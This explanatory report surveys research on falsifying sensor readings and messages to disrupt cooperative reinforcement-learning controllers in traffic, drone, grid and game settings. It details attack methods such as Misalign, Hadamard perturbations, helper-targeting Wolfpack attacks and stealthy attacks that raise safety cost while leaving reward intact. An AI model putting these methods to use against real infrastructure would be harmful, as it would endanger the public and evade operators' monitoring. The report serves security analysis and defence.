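# Deployment risks of cooperative multi-agent systems in transport, defence and infrastructure

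## Teams of learned controllers and the readings they act on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Cooperative multi-agent learning extends this method to several programs that work as a team for a shared reward. Engineers have proposed such teams for traffic signals, road vehicles, drones, power grids and mobile phone networks, where many controllers are in different places and none can observe the whole system. Each controller acts on readings such as detector counts, positions, voltages and messages from other controllers. Someone who can falsify a reading can therefore change what a controller does without touching its software. Because the controllers depend on one another, a false reading given to one may also disrupt others.

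### Learning from reward

The controller of a traffic signal at a single junction is an example of an *agent*. Every few seconds it receives an *observation*, a list of numbers about its surroundings such as the count of vehicles in each lane. It then picks an *action*, in this case which approach gets the green light. After the traffic moves, it receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result (for example, the negative of the total waiting time). The *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action. It is usually a neural network, which training adjusts over many simulated hours so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

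Learned controllers are trained to raise the expected sum of rewards over the whole run, as Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024) set out for power grids, railways and air traffic in *AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures*. A traffic signal may therefore hold back a short queue now to prevent a long one later. Errors also accumulate over the run. An image classifier that misreads one photograph makes one mistake, but a signal that misreads a queue sets the wrong lights, which changes the next queue it has to read. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this compounding as a basic difference from supervised learning, the method used to train classifiers.

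Agents use the reward only for training. Amato (2024) points out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that policies do not take the reward as an input, so agents can run without one. A deployed agent that acts on false readings therefore receives no drop in reward that could indicate the error.

### One reward, many partial views

A single program controlling the traffic signals at ten junctions, with four choices of green at each, would face more than a million combinations (4¹⁰) at every step. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (2019) calls central learning infeasible for large networks for this reason, and gives each junction its own agent, which then sees only part of the traffic. Jin, Du and colleagues call such a team "fully cooperative" in *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making*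 (2025) if all its agents share an identical reward.

The standard formal model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), comes from *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. One of the paper's examples is a pair of robots pushing a box. Communication takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so between messages each has to act on its own sensors alone. Amato's version of the model has nine parts, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, with the observation sets written here as Ωᵢ. Bold letters stand for one item from every agent.

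| Symbol | Meaning | In a network of traffic signals |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of n agents | the signal controllers |
| S | the possible true states s, with probabilities b₀ for the starting state | the position and speed of every vehicle, the colour of every light |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i; one from each agent makes the joint action **a** | which approach gets green at junction i |
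| T | T(s, **a**, s′), the probability that **a** in state s leads to state s′ | how traffic moves under those lights |
| R | R(s, **a**), the single reward for the whole team | minus the total delay in the network |
| Ωᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | detector readings at junction i, plus any messages |
| O | O(**o**, **a**, s′), the probability that the agents receive the joint observation **o** after **a** has led to s′ | how detectors respond to traffic, ordinary errors included |
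| H | the horizon, the number of steps in a run | the steps in one rush hour |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which weights a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ | how much later delay counts against present delay |

Agent i follows a local policy πᵢ, which maps its own history hᵢ of observations and actions to its next action. The joint policy π is the set of all n local policies. The goal of training is to find the π that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, **a**ₜ), summed over the steps t.

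The transition function T and reward function R depend on what every agent does, while agent i's policy πᵢ depends only on what that agent has received. For example, whether a green light at one junction helps depends on the lights at the next, but the agent must infer their state from its own readings. A policy that uses the agent's history can also keep responding to a false reading after the sensor has returned to normal. Some designs avoid this by using only the latest observation, but Amato warns that they can perform arbitrarily worse in general.

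Finding the best joint policy exactly is impractical for all but tiny teams. Bernstein and colleagues proved that even with two agents the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so any exact method will probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case. With two actions, two possible observations and five steps, for example, an agent can encounter 31 histories, which allows 2³¹ policies, or about two billion. A pair of agents has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies. Neural networks find good policies without searching that whole space, but nothing guarantees that they find the best one, or that the policy they find behaves sensibly on histories that did not occur in training.

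### Trained together, acting separately

There are three ways to train a team. One controller can learn and act for every agent, but it must then handle the million combinations. Each agent can instead learn alone and treat the others as part of its surroundings, but because the others are also learning, those surroundings keep changing and training may never settle. According to Amato, the most common approach is to train the agents together and then let them act separately. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm can use the true state and every agent's observations. Afterwards, each agent has only its own policy and its own inputs.

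Value decomposition networks, a design from 2017, train a team of agents together but let each one choose its own actions afterwards. Let Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) be the score that agent i's network assigns to action aᵢ given the agent's history hᵢ. Training adjusts all the networks at once so that the sum Q₁ + … + Qₙ predicts the team's future reward. The sum is largest when each term is largest, so after training each agent takes the action with its own highest score, and the team needs no central computer. The sum is a crude approximation, and later designs combine the scores more flexibly while still letting each agent choose alone.

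The training algorithm had access to the true state, but a deployed agent has only its inputs, and the basic design includes no way to compare one agent's readings with another's.

### From the road surface to the policy

In a network of learned traffic signals, one reading might be the queue on the northern approach to a junction. An induction loop, a coil of wire under the road surface, registers the vehicles that pass over it, and roadside software turns the pulses into an estimate of the queue. *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control Using a Novel Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses two numbers per lane: the delay of the first vehicle in seconds and the total number of vehicles approaching. The paper takes both from simulated detectors in its experiments and names induction loops near the junction as the practical source. A loop covers only a short piece of road, so a real estimate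 would involve some inference that the simulation does not need.

The estimate goes into the junction's own observation. Where junctions can share information, as *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Traffic Signal Control Optimization* (2021) assumes, the junction also sends a copy to its neighbours for use in their observations. Software scales the numbers and passes them to the policy, which selects a green phase. The signal hardware then switches the lamps, and the resulting traffic passes over the loops again.

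An outsider could falsify the reading at three places along this path:

- At the sensor, by spoofing, that is, sending a signal that the sensor accepts as real. Everything downstream inherits the error, including the copies that go to neighbours.
- In the message, by altering it between sender and receiver. The two junctions then hold different numbers for the same queue.
- In the estimate, by breaking into the computer that produces or stores it.

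If a person sends real cars into the northern lane, the queue actually is longer, and the policy should respond.

Most attack studies assume that the attacker already has access. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) compare an attacker who can read and alter observations to a man in the middle of a communication link, and one who can alter but not read them to someone spoofing GPS or lidar (laser ranging). They explicitly assume that the attacker can insert false values. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same assumption across the field, with an attacker who can already access or infer the agent's observation channels. Such studies therefore show how much damage an attacker with access can do, but not how likely an attacker is to gain it.

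### What counts as observation manipulation

In observation manipulation, the agent receives o + d instead of its true observation o. The manipulation changes neither the agent's policy nor the physical world. The perturbation budget, usually written ε, limits the size of d. In the most common version, no number in the observation may change by more than ε. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this formally for one agent, whose policy acts on the false state while the world evolves from the true one. The paper gives the example of a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

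An attack budget must be converted into physical units to show how far an attacker can change a reading on a road or a power line. Suppose the software divides vehicle counts by 40, so that 12 approaching vehicles become 0.30. A budget of 0.1 then lets the attacker show the policy anything from 8 to 16 vehicles. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, whose test tasks include traffic signals and grid voltage, allowed 0.1 when every agent was under attack and 0.2 when only one was. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead added up the changes to all 96 numbers in an observation, each ranging from −1 to 1, and the total averaged 8.3. These figures are not comparable. A budget represents an attacker's wish to avoid detection,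 but it does not limit a real intruder, who could spoof a position that is wrong by kilometres if nobody is checking.

Poisoned training and stolen control can look, from outside, like an attack on an agent's readings. In poisoned training, the attacker corrupts the rewards, observations or actions from which the policy learns, and the finished policy then misbehaves even on unaltered readings. In stolen control, the attacker issues the agent's actions directly, bypassing the policy. This gives the attacker more power than changing observations by a limited amount, which can produce only the actions that the policy would choose for some reading within that limit. However, Lin and colleagues found the gap small in their simulated team.

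Ordinary sensor failure is harder to distinguish from an attack because the false readings may be identical, though in a failure nobody chose them. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses random errors, drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε, as a baseline for measuring deliberate ones. The function O in the formal model already covers random errors, and training can prepare a policy for them. But O does not cover an adversary who picks the worst error for each state, as Zhang and colleagues show with a three-state example. Their adversary makes each state look like one that calls for a different action, so the policy that is optimal without an attack is wrong every time and earns no reward. A policy that acts at random is unaffected and still earns some. A detector's average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how useful its readings would be under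 attack.

### Other fleets that share the name

Writers use "multi-agent" and "swarm" for systems that contain no learned team. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, uses "swarm" for anything from three to thousands of coordinated drones and gives light shows as a current example. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that light shows are entirely pre-programmed. It describes today's military "swarms" as one operator controlling many platforms that have some automatic functions on board.

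Fixed rules also run much of the grid. Mussi and colleagues reported in 2024 that expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, remained prevalent in commercial products and grid automation. A central optimiser, by contrast, is a single program that computes the actions of the whole fleet. This program may itself be learned. Amato classes AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, as one central agent, even though it moves an entire army.

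All of these systems can suffer from false readings. A drone on a pre-programmed route still needs to know where it is, and a remote pilot can believe a false map. The experimental evidence on learned teams does not apply to them, because it concerns how neural policies respond to small changes in their inputs and how one agent's error disrupts policies that trained alongside it.

### Four questions for every application

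1. Does a learned policy choose the action? Much of the AI in infrastructure predicts or advises. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from US and allied security agencies, lists typical uses from field sensors up to business networks. Most are fault detection, maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators, though some local controllers already run small trained models for tasks such as load balancing. If a person or a fixed rule makes the final choice, a false reading has to get past that too.

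2. Do the agents' actions depend on one another? The link may run through a shared reward in training, through messages, or through the physical world, as when one junction's green light fills the next junction's queue. Ten copies of a policy in ten unconnected towns are not a team, although all ten may share a weakness.

3. Can an outsider alter an input? The answer has to name the place (sensor, message or estimate), say whether the attacker must be nearby or inside the network, and say how many agents the false value would reach. An attack that works in simulation does not settle any of this.

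4. Does an independent safety layer limit the harm? This means a device or rule outside the policy that blocks dangerous actions whatever the policy chooses. CISA warns that manipulation of AI data, models or software can bypass functional safety measures, so the layer's own inputs matter: one that relies on the same falsified sensor is not independent in the way that counts. Its scope matters as well. A device that forbids conflicting green lights can prevent a collision, but it will let a green light shine on an empty road while the queue next to it grows.

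## Why cooperation changes the damage a false reading can do

When a controller works alone, a false reading harms only that controller's task. In a team, one false reading can cause a wider failure in four ways. The task may need every agent to act correctly, so one mistake ruins it. Teammates may react to the misled agent and go wrong themselves. All the agents may run copies of one policy, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the rest. Finally, one corrupted source may feed many agents. Cooperation can also reduce the damage, because the other agents sometimes make up for a misled one.

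### Tasks that need everyone and tasks with spares

Suppose each agent errs independently with probability 0.1. A task that needs all three of its agents to be right succeeds with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. A task that needs all ten agents to be right succeeds only 34.9% of the time. When three drones search the same field for one target and any one of them is enough, the task fails only if all three err, so it succeeds 99.9% of the time.

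Now suppose all the errors come from one shared source, such as a positioning service that every agent uses, which gives the whole team a false reading 10% of the time. Every task then succeeds 90% of the time, however many agents it needs. The ten-agent task succeeds more often than before because the errors now coincide. The task with spares loses the most reliability. Its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 10%, so the two extra drones no longer help.

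The last column below covers an attacker who misleads one chosen agent for certain while the others still err independently.

| The task succeeds if | Independent errors | One shared source | One agent misled for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten agents are right | 34.9% | 90% | 0% |
| all three are right | 72.9% | 90% | 0% |
| at least two of three are right | 97.2% | 90% | 81% |
| at least one of three is right | 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

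Redundancy protects well against an attacker who can reach only one agent but poorly against a shared fault, even one that causes few of the errors. If each agent still errs 10% of the time but a tenth of those errors come from a common source, a task that needs only one of three agents to be right fails about 1.07% of the time, more than ten times as often as with independent errors. The 10% rate covers only accidental errors. An attacker who controls the shared source can mislead every agent at a chosen moment, which would reduce the success rate in every row of the table to 0%.

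The example treats each agent as either right or wrong and ignores how agents respond to one another. Learning how they respond requires experiments on trained teams.

### One misled player in a team of five

Lin and colleagues were the first to show that false readings at a single agent can defeat a whole learned team. The team played the strategy game StarCraft II, with five units on each side and one agent for each allied unit. The agents had learned together through QMIX, a design that combines their scores more flexibly than by adding them up. The attacker could alter only what one unit observed.

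The attack has two steps, because a wrong action is not always harmful. First, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy that picks the victim's actions that would do the most damage over the whole battle. They held the other four agents' policies fixed, so they only had to train one agent to minimise the team's reward. They could not rely on QMIX's own estimate of team reward to find the most damaging actions, because QMIX learns that estimate assuming that every agent chooses its best action, and the estimate becomes unreliable once an agent stops doing so.

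In the second step, they searched for a change to the victim's observation that would make its policy choose the damaging action. Some actions were hard to induce, so they refined the first step to penalise target actions far from those the victim would have preferred. An attacker needs to mislead the victim only at the moments that matter. Together, the two steps cut the team's win rate from 98.9% to 0% and its average reward from 20 to 9.4.

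For the first step, the attacker needed only to query the victim's policy and run the game. The second step required the policy's internal parameters and the victim's true observations, which makes the full attack white-box. Lin and colleagues suggested that a surrogate policy could replace this access but did not test one. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, object that even the first step is impractical because training the damaging policy takes a great many losing games. They also found that an attacker who chooses which agents to mislead can do more harm than one who always misleads the same agent.

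A control experiment helps explain the 0% win rate. When Lin and colleagues took over the victim and made it act at random, the team won only 3.4% of its games, against 99.8% with no interference. Most of the damage to the win rate therefore came from losing one unit's useful work, and skilful sabotage added little. Replays are consistent with this interpretation. The misled unit typically walked away from its team and hid until the others were nearly defeated, leaving four units to fight five.

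The size of the damage also depends on how it is measured. Random actions cut the team's reward by a little under half, from 20 to 11.1, but eliminated almost all its wins, because a battle is either won or lost. A traffic network has no such threshold in normal use, so one badly timed junction causes some delay. A power grid does have thresholds, because protective equipment disconnects a line once its current exceeds a limit. The StarCraft result is strong evidence about tasks that need every agent and have a sharp line between success and failure, but much weaker evidence about tasks that can tolerate one agent's mistakes.

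### How one agent's mistake reaches the others

When a false reading misleads one agent, its action changes the real conditions that its teammates observe. Their sensors may be working correctly but detect a situation that training may never have covered, such as an unusually large group of cars from a junction that held its green light too long.

*Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, studies this route in isolation. The attacker takes over one agent's actions but does not tamper with the other agents' observations. One version picks the actions that would change the teammates' behaviour most. Across two simple movement games and StarCraft II, team reward fell by between 33% and 89.6%. These figures include the loss of the hijacked agent's own contribution, so they overstate the effect of the teammates' reactions.

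Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, traced how failures spread from agent to agent. They measured how sharply each agent's policy responds to small changes in its observation, and flagged an agent when this sensitivity left its normal range. In one simulated navigation run with five agents, they disturbed agent 3 during steps 5 to 8. The method flagged agent 1 first, at step 7, while agent 3's own sensitivity changed comparatively little.

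To explain such cases, they used the *critic*, a network that estimates future reward from the state and every agent's action. Let g be the rate at which agent i's predicted cost changes with agent j's action, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that rate changes. A small deviation by j has a growing effect on i if gᵀHg is positive, but the effect levels off if gᵀHg is negative. The sign can change over time for the same pair of agents, so the same disturbance may spread at one step and die out at another.

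Shefin and colleagues tested this by applying identical disturbances at sensitive and insensitive moments of the same run. With one of their two training methods, the disturbance at the sensitive moment caused longer instability in 77.7% of pairs in the three-agent navigation task, but in only 54.5% in StarCraft, barely above chance. Timing matters in some tasks, but the critic does not reliably identify the sensitive moments in every task.

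The method first flagged a downstream agent instead of the one where the failure began in 0.9% to 16% of runs, depending on the task and training method. This is often enough to matter, because an engineer could investigate the first controller to misbehave, find nothing wrong with its sensors and wrongly conclude that there was no attack. The method also assumes that each failure starts at a single agent, which would not be true if a shared source were corrupted.

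### Copied policies and shared sources

Engineers often give every agent the same policy, a practice called parameter sharing. This saves training time because each agent's experience improves the network they all use. However, an attacker who finds an input that misleads one agent can use it to mislead any other agent in a similar situation. The attacker does not need to find a new weakness each time, but still has to reach every agent, because sharing a policy does not pass the false reading from one agent to the next.

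In 82,620 experiments on robot hands, quadrotor drones, traffic signals and grid voltage, Li and colleagues included a comparison of agents that share one policy with agents that each have their own. On average, sharing reduced normal performance, performance under disturbance and recovery afterwards. They give two reasons. First, different junctions and grid nodes need different strategies, which a single network learns less well. Second, a shared policy learns to rely on teammates behaving as it does, so it performs poorly when some of them are disturbed. But sharing helped when the agents were alike, so for a fleet of identical drones the training benefit may well outweigh the risk. The averages combine 13 kinds of disturbance and do not show how much of the loss comes from weaknesses copied to every agent.

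A shared source spreads a false value more directly, because it reaches many agents without further effort by the attacker. The source could be a map server, a forecast of electricity demand or a detector that sends its count to several junctions. Separate policies offer limited protection, since policies that differ in detail can all respond sensibly to the same wrong number and all be wrong.

Test results for one pattern of attack do not carry over to another. Li and colleagues found that how well a team withstood small disturbances to every agent was a poor guide to how well it withstood a larger disturbance to one. A team that tolerates slight noise in every detector may still fail when one detector is badly wrong.

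### Safety violations that leave the reward intact

Some teams learn under safety constraints. Each agent then has a safety cost as well as a reward, and training seeks the highest reward that keeps each agent's expected cost below a set limit. One might expect this to make a team harder to attack. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested it in three simulated settings:

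- A running robot, with different agents moving different parts of its body, has to pass moving obstacles in a corridor. It incurs a cost of 1 at each step at which it is too close to one.
- Two robotic hands turn objects around each other, with six agents sharing the control. A cost of 1 applies whenever one particular finger moves outside its permitted range.
- Vehicles cross a junction that has no traffic lights. The cost rises as nearby vehicles come closer to colliding.

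The attacker compromises a randomly chosen subset of agents and can alter only their observations, within a perturbation budget. The attack is white-box and uses the global state, the agents' policies and the critics that predict reward and cost. The attacker chooses harmful actions for all the compromised agents jointly, then searches for observations that would make their policies take those actions.

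The next table shows results for the robotic hands under the version of the attack that directly targets safety cost, with a budget of 0.06. Each row is a team trained with a different method.

| Training method | Cost, no attack | One agent | Two agents | Three agents | Reward, no attack | Reward, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 618.7 | 626.6 |
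| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 632.9 | 634.9 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 | 542.7 | 552.4 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 | 526.3 | 537.6 |

The MAPPO-Lag team had no violations without an attack, and none under random noise of the same size as the attack, so testing it with noisy sensors would have suggested that it was perfectly safe. In the MACPO team, however, random noise on three agents raised the cost to 128.8, almost as much as the designed attack did. The noise also lowered that team's reward to 497.4, while the designed attack left the reward slightly above normal.

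An attack that pushes agents past a safety limit can leave reward unchanged or raise it, because the limit usually stops the team from doing something useful. A robot hand that can bend a finger too far has more ways to turn the object, and a car that accepts smaller gaps crosses the junction sooner. An operator who monitored only delay or throughput would have no reason to investigate. The paper counts an attack as stealthy if average reward does not fall, so a monitor that measured the safety cost directly could still detect it.

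### Why an upper bound does not show how fast damage grows

The same paper proves a ceiling on the extra safety cost from one step of attack:

extra cost ≤ 2m²εLk(p + γ/(1 − γ))

Here m is the number of compromised agents, ε is the perturbation budget, and γ is the discount factor. L limits how quickly an agent's action probabilities can change with its observation, k scales how much one agent's action can affect the predicted cost, and p is the highest possible probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The paper suggests that compromising more agents could do more harm than enlarging each false reading, because the upper bound grows with the square of m but only in proportion to ε.

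The inequality gives only an upper limit on the damage. The actual damage could grow in proportion to m, or stop growing after the first agent, and still satisfy it. For a whole run, the paper's only lower limit is zero.

The published formula contains m² because it multiplies two worst cases that each grow with m. Altering m observations can shift the team's action probabilities by at most mLε, and changing m agents' actions can move the predicted cost by at most m times what one agent can do. The paper's assumptions also support a lower ceiling. If the compromised agents' readings are falsified one at a time, starting from the unattacked team, each change shifts one agent's action probabilities by at most Lε. That agent can move the predicted cost by at most k(p + γ/(1 − γ)), whatever the others do. Each change therefore adds at most 2Lεk(p + γ/(1 − γ)), and m changes add at most m times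 as much. With three compromised agents, the one-step ceiling is three times the ceiling for one, whereas the published formula allows nine times.

The measurements are also far from a square law. In the robotic-hands table, three compromised agents added between 1.6 and 3.2 times as much cost as one did. As the paper suggests, the number of compromised agents mattered more than the size of the false readings. Raising the budget often made little difference, and beyond about 0.06 it sometimes weakened the attack.

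Two false readings can still do more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone. If one driver at a junction misjudges a gap, the other can brake, but if both misjudge it, neither brakes and they can crash. Even then, the combined harm stays under the ceiling.

### Teammates that compensate, and an attack on the helpers

The braking driver is an example of what *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls cooperative resistance. Suppose a team is operating at its safety limit and a compromised agent's action raises the predicted cost. The paper proves that if the deviation is small and the healthy agents can still influence that cost, some adjustment by them would cancel the increase. It does not prove that trained policies find that adjustment. Resistance also depends on the healthy agents responding to the problem, and each sees only its own observations.

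In the simulated junction, healthy vehicles changed their actions more from step to step as the cost rose, which is consistent with an attempt to compensate. Costs still rose in every team in the table above, so compensation was incomplete at best. The attack also accounts for compensation by searching for the actions that do the most harm after the healthy agents have made their best limited correction.

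Li and colleagues found that teams that performed better in normal conditions also tended to do better under mild disturbance, but the link weakened as the disturbance became more severe. They tested recovery separately by starting a new run from the disturbed state with the disturbance removed. Some policies coped with continuous noise but could not recover from an unusual starting position, and others did the reverse. A team may therefore fail to recover even after its readings return to normal.

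In StarCraft, units compensate for a teammate in difficulty by moving to guard or heal it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on those helpers. It disrupts one randomly chosen agent for a single step, estimates which teammates' action scores will change most in response, and disrupts those teammates for the next three steps. A separate network predicts when such a sequence would do the most damage.

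Without an attack, teams trained with standard QMIX won 98.7% of battles, averaged over six scenarios. They won 78.6% when the attacker picked agents, moments and actions at random, and 69.6% against attackers trained to target one agent at a time. Unlike the attack by Lin and colleagues, these attacks were limited to a small number of steps per battle, and the teams usually won despite them. Against Wolfpack, the teams won 39.4% on average, ranging from 10.4% in one scenario to 84.4% in another.

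Part of the difference arises because Wolfpack disrupts several agents at once. But Lee and colleagues also tried versions that chose the follow-up targets by distance or at random, and these did less damage in the two scenarios they examined, so hitting the helpers does seem to matter in itself. Teams can train for this attack. After practice against Wolfpack, they won 93.4% of battles under the same attack, with unattacked agents learning to cover for the helpers. A later section discusses how far such training can be trusted.

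Wolfpack changes actions directly rather than observations, so 39.4% is not an estimate of what false readings would do. Li and colleagues found that robustness to altered actions is a poor predictor of robustness to altered observations. Wolfpack also requires an attacker who can reach whichever agents come to help. Breaking into one roadside cabinet does not give that access, but controlling the communication network that links all the cabinets might.

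## What an attacker needs to know and to reach

To mislead a learned team, an attacker has to work out which false readings would do harm and then get them into the controllers. Published attacks differ widely in how much knowledge and access they assume. Lin and colleagues used the victim's complete policy but altered the readings of only one agent. Later attacks need far less knowledge, though some compensate with access to many more agents.

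### From full access to none

| What the attacker has | What it makes possible | A real position that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's parameters | Calculating which small change to a reading will change the action | An employee of the supplier, or someone who has extracted the software from a captured drone |
| The training environment but not the policy | Training a surrogate policy, or rehearsing an attack | Someone with the same simulator and a published training method |
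| Recorded observations and actions | Training a surrogate policy that imitates the original | An eavesdropper on a link that carries both sensor data and commands |
| Recorded observations only | Learning how the agents' readings normally relate to one another | An eavesdropper on a link that carries only sensor data |
| Only the ability to disturb inputs | Adding random noise or a prepared pattern | Someone with a transmitter near a sensor |

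Only an attacker in the top row can mount a white-box attack, using the policy's parameters to calculate a gradient that shows which numbers in the observation to change and in which direction. An attacker without the parameters can calculate an approximate gradient from a surrogate policy. This often works because different policies trained for the same task tend to fail on the same altered inputs.

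Andam and colleagues argue that attacks that assume less knowledge apply to more systems. But an attacker who knows more does not necessarily have more access. A supplier's employee may know the policy's parameters but be unable to alter a detector at a junction, while a person with a transmitter beside the road may know nothing about the policy.

An attack labelled "black-box" can also depend on demanding assumptions. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that trains surrogate models on recorded observations and actions, then alters one agent's readings at each step. But a separate policy must first learn which agent to target and which action to induce. During this phase the attacker uses the true state and the team's reward, and can take full control of the chosen agent. The paper's real-world parallel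 is a driver who overrides an automated car. The attacker therefore needs a recording and many practice runs with the team itself or a faithful simulation of it.

### Making the agents disagree

Andam and colleagues asked whether an attacker who knows too little to train a surrogate can still do serious damage. They start from the idea that agents need consistent views of their surroundings to cooperate, so an attacker can disrupt them by making those views conflict, without knowing how any policy would respond. If two robots must intercept a moving target and each perceives it in a different place, they may head for different places. In StarCraft, units win by concentrating their fire on the weakest enemy, so false health readings that make a different enemy look weakest to each unit can split their fire.

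Their main attack, Misalign, begins by recording the observations of all n agents. The attacker uses the recording to train an *alignment network*, f, which predicts each agent's observation from everyone else's. Its error is

L(**o**) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖²

where oᵢ is agent i's observation and o₋ᵢ stands for the observations of all the others. The error is small when the agents' views fit together. At each step of the attack, the attacker searches for the changes **d**, with no number altered by more than the budget ε, that make L(**o** + **d**) as large as possible. The attacker has to know the number of agents and the size and numerical range of their observations, but not their actions, rewards or policies.

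A second attack, Hadamard, works without reading any observations. It pushes each agent's observation in a direction perpendicular to the directions used for the others. Opposite directions would separate two agents further, but three or more directions cannot all be opposite to one another. If each observation had four numbers, the changes for four agents could be:

- (+ε, +ε, +ε, +ε)
- (+ε, −ε, +ε, −ε)
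- (+ε, +ε, −ε, −ε)
- (+ε, −ε, −ε, +ε)

Any two of these rows match in two places and differ in the other two. The method is a heuristic, with no proof that perpendicular changes cause the most disagreement.

### How the uninformed attacks performed

The researchers tested both attacks on 22 tasks. In ten, three or four agents collect food on a grid. In six, four robots fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. The other six are StarCraft battles with teams of 5 to 27. They compared the results with those of a white-box attack, an imitation attack that trains a surrogate from observations and actions, and the most harmful of several kinds of random noise.

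Misalign or Hadamard matched or beat the imitation attack in six of the ten foraging tasks and came close to it in five of the six warehouse tasks. In StarCraft, Misalign did more damage than the imitation attack at many budgets on five of the six maps, and nearly matched the white-box attack on two.

These comparisons slightly overstate how well the uninformed attacks perform relative to informed ones. The white-box attack only makes each agent's best action less likely at each step, while the attack by Lin and colleagues plans for the most damage over a whole run, so a stronger informed attack exists. The imitation attack could also be stronger, since it learned from only 5,000 recorded steps and a patient eavesdropper could collect more. Still, keeping the policy secret clearly did not protect these teams.

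Misalign also needed little data. It normally trained on 5,000 steps, but 1,000 were enough for strong results, and 100,000 brought no consistent improvement. If a traffic signal read its detectors every five seconds, 1,000 steps would take about 83 minutes. A real attacker might well need longer, because traffic changes over the day and the week, whereas a game restarts from similar conditions each time.

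Andam and colleagues suggest that delay is a more realistic goal for a weak attacker than complete failure, since longer runs use more energy and computing time. In the foraging tasks, Misalign lengthened runs by up to 285.8% at a budget of 0.75, the largest they report. At a budget of 0.1, runs ranged from 5.7% shorter to 34.4% longer than normal. In three tasks the increase was identical at 0.5 and 0.75, probably because every run had reached the game's step limit, which would mean the agents failed to finish rather than finished late.

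Both attacks worked poorly in some settings. When agents could see only adjacent squares, their observations overlapped less, the alignment network had less to learn from, and Hadamard matched or beat Misalign. Junctions a kilometre apart may resemble this case more than they resemble StarCraft units standing side by side. Hadamard was hardly better than random noise on three StarCraft maps. Misalign stayed strong only when the attacker compromised at least half of the agents. When only a few were compromised, it sometimes helped the team, and one foraging team finished 9.7% sooner under attack.

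When the attacker could compromise only some of the agents, the alignment network also helped in choosing which ones. Hadamard changes lowered rewards further when the attacker used the network to choose agents than when it chose them at random. The extra drop averaged 11.5% of normal reward in foraging and about 6% in the other two groups. An eavesdropper could therefore combine a short recording with a crude way of disturbing inputs.

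### Access to many agents, and the chance of detection

The main limit of this work is how much access it assumes. At every step, Misalign needs the whole team's current observations and must change at least half of them before the policies act. A single roadside transmitter cannot do this. An intruder in the server or network that links the controllers perhaps could, but might also be able to send false commands directly.

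The Hadamard attack requires control over individual numbers, though not eavesdropping, so the paper's comparison with sensor spoofing is only partly valid. A false GPS signal can shift a drone's position, but it cannot also raise one battery reading and lower the next in a prepared pattern. The result is therefore better evidence of what an intruder inside the data system could do than of what someone with a transmitter could do.

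Andam and colleagues leave detection to future work. Their attack may be easy to notice, because it deliberately makes the agents' readings inconsistent. An operator could train a similar alignment network on the team's own records and raise an alarm when its error grows. They did not test this, and the alarm would work less well where the agents' views barely overlap.

Chen and colleagues tested detection with a program that predicts each agent's likely actions and flags unusual ones. The program's F1 score combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of real cases it caught, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives results for two StarCraft maps, with the attacker active at every step.

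| Attack | Wins, 8 agents | Detection score | Wins, 27 agents | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 94% | – |
| One agent, chosen anew at each step | 0% | 0.59 | 28% | 0.36 |
| One fixed agent, using the method of Lin and colleagues | 32% | 0.69 | 47% | 0.62 |
| Random changes to every agent | 6% | 0.86 | 23% | 0.91 |

On the smaller map, random changes to every agent did almost as much damage as the designed attack, and on the larger map they did slightly more. But the random changes were two to three times as large and much easier to detect. The designed attack compromised only one agent at a time, though the attacker needed access to all of them. The detector checked only actions, so its scores do not show what a check on the readings would have caught.

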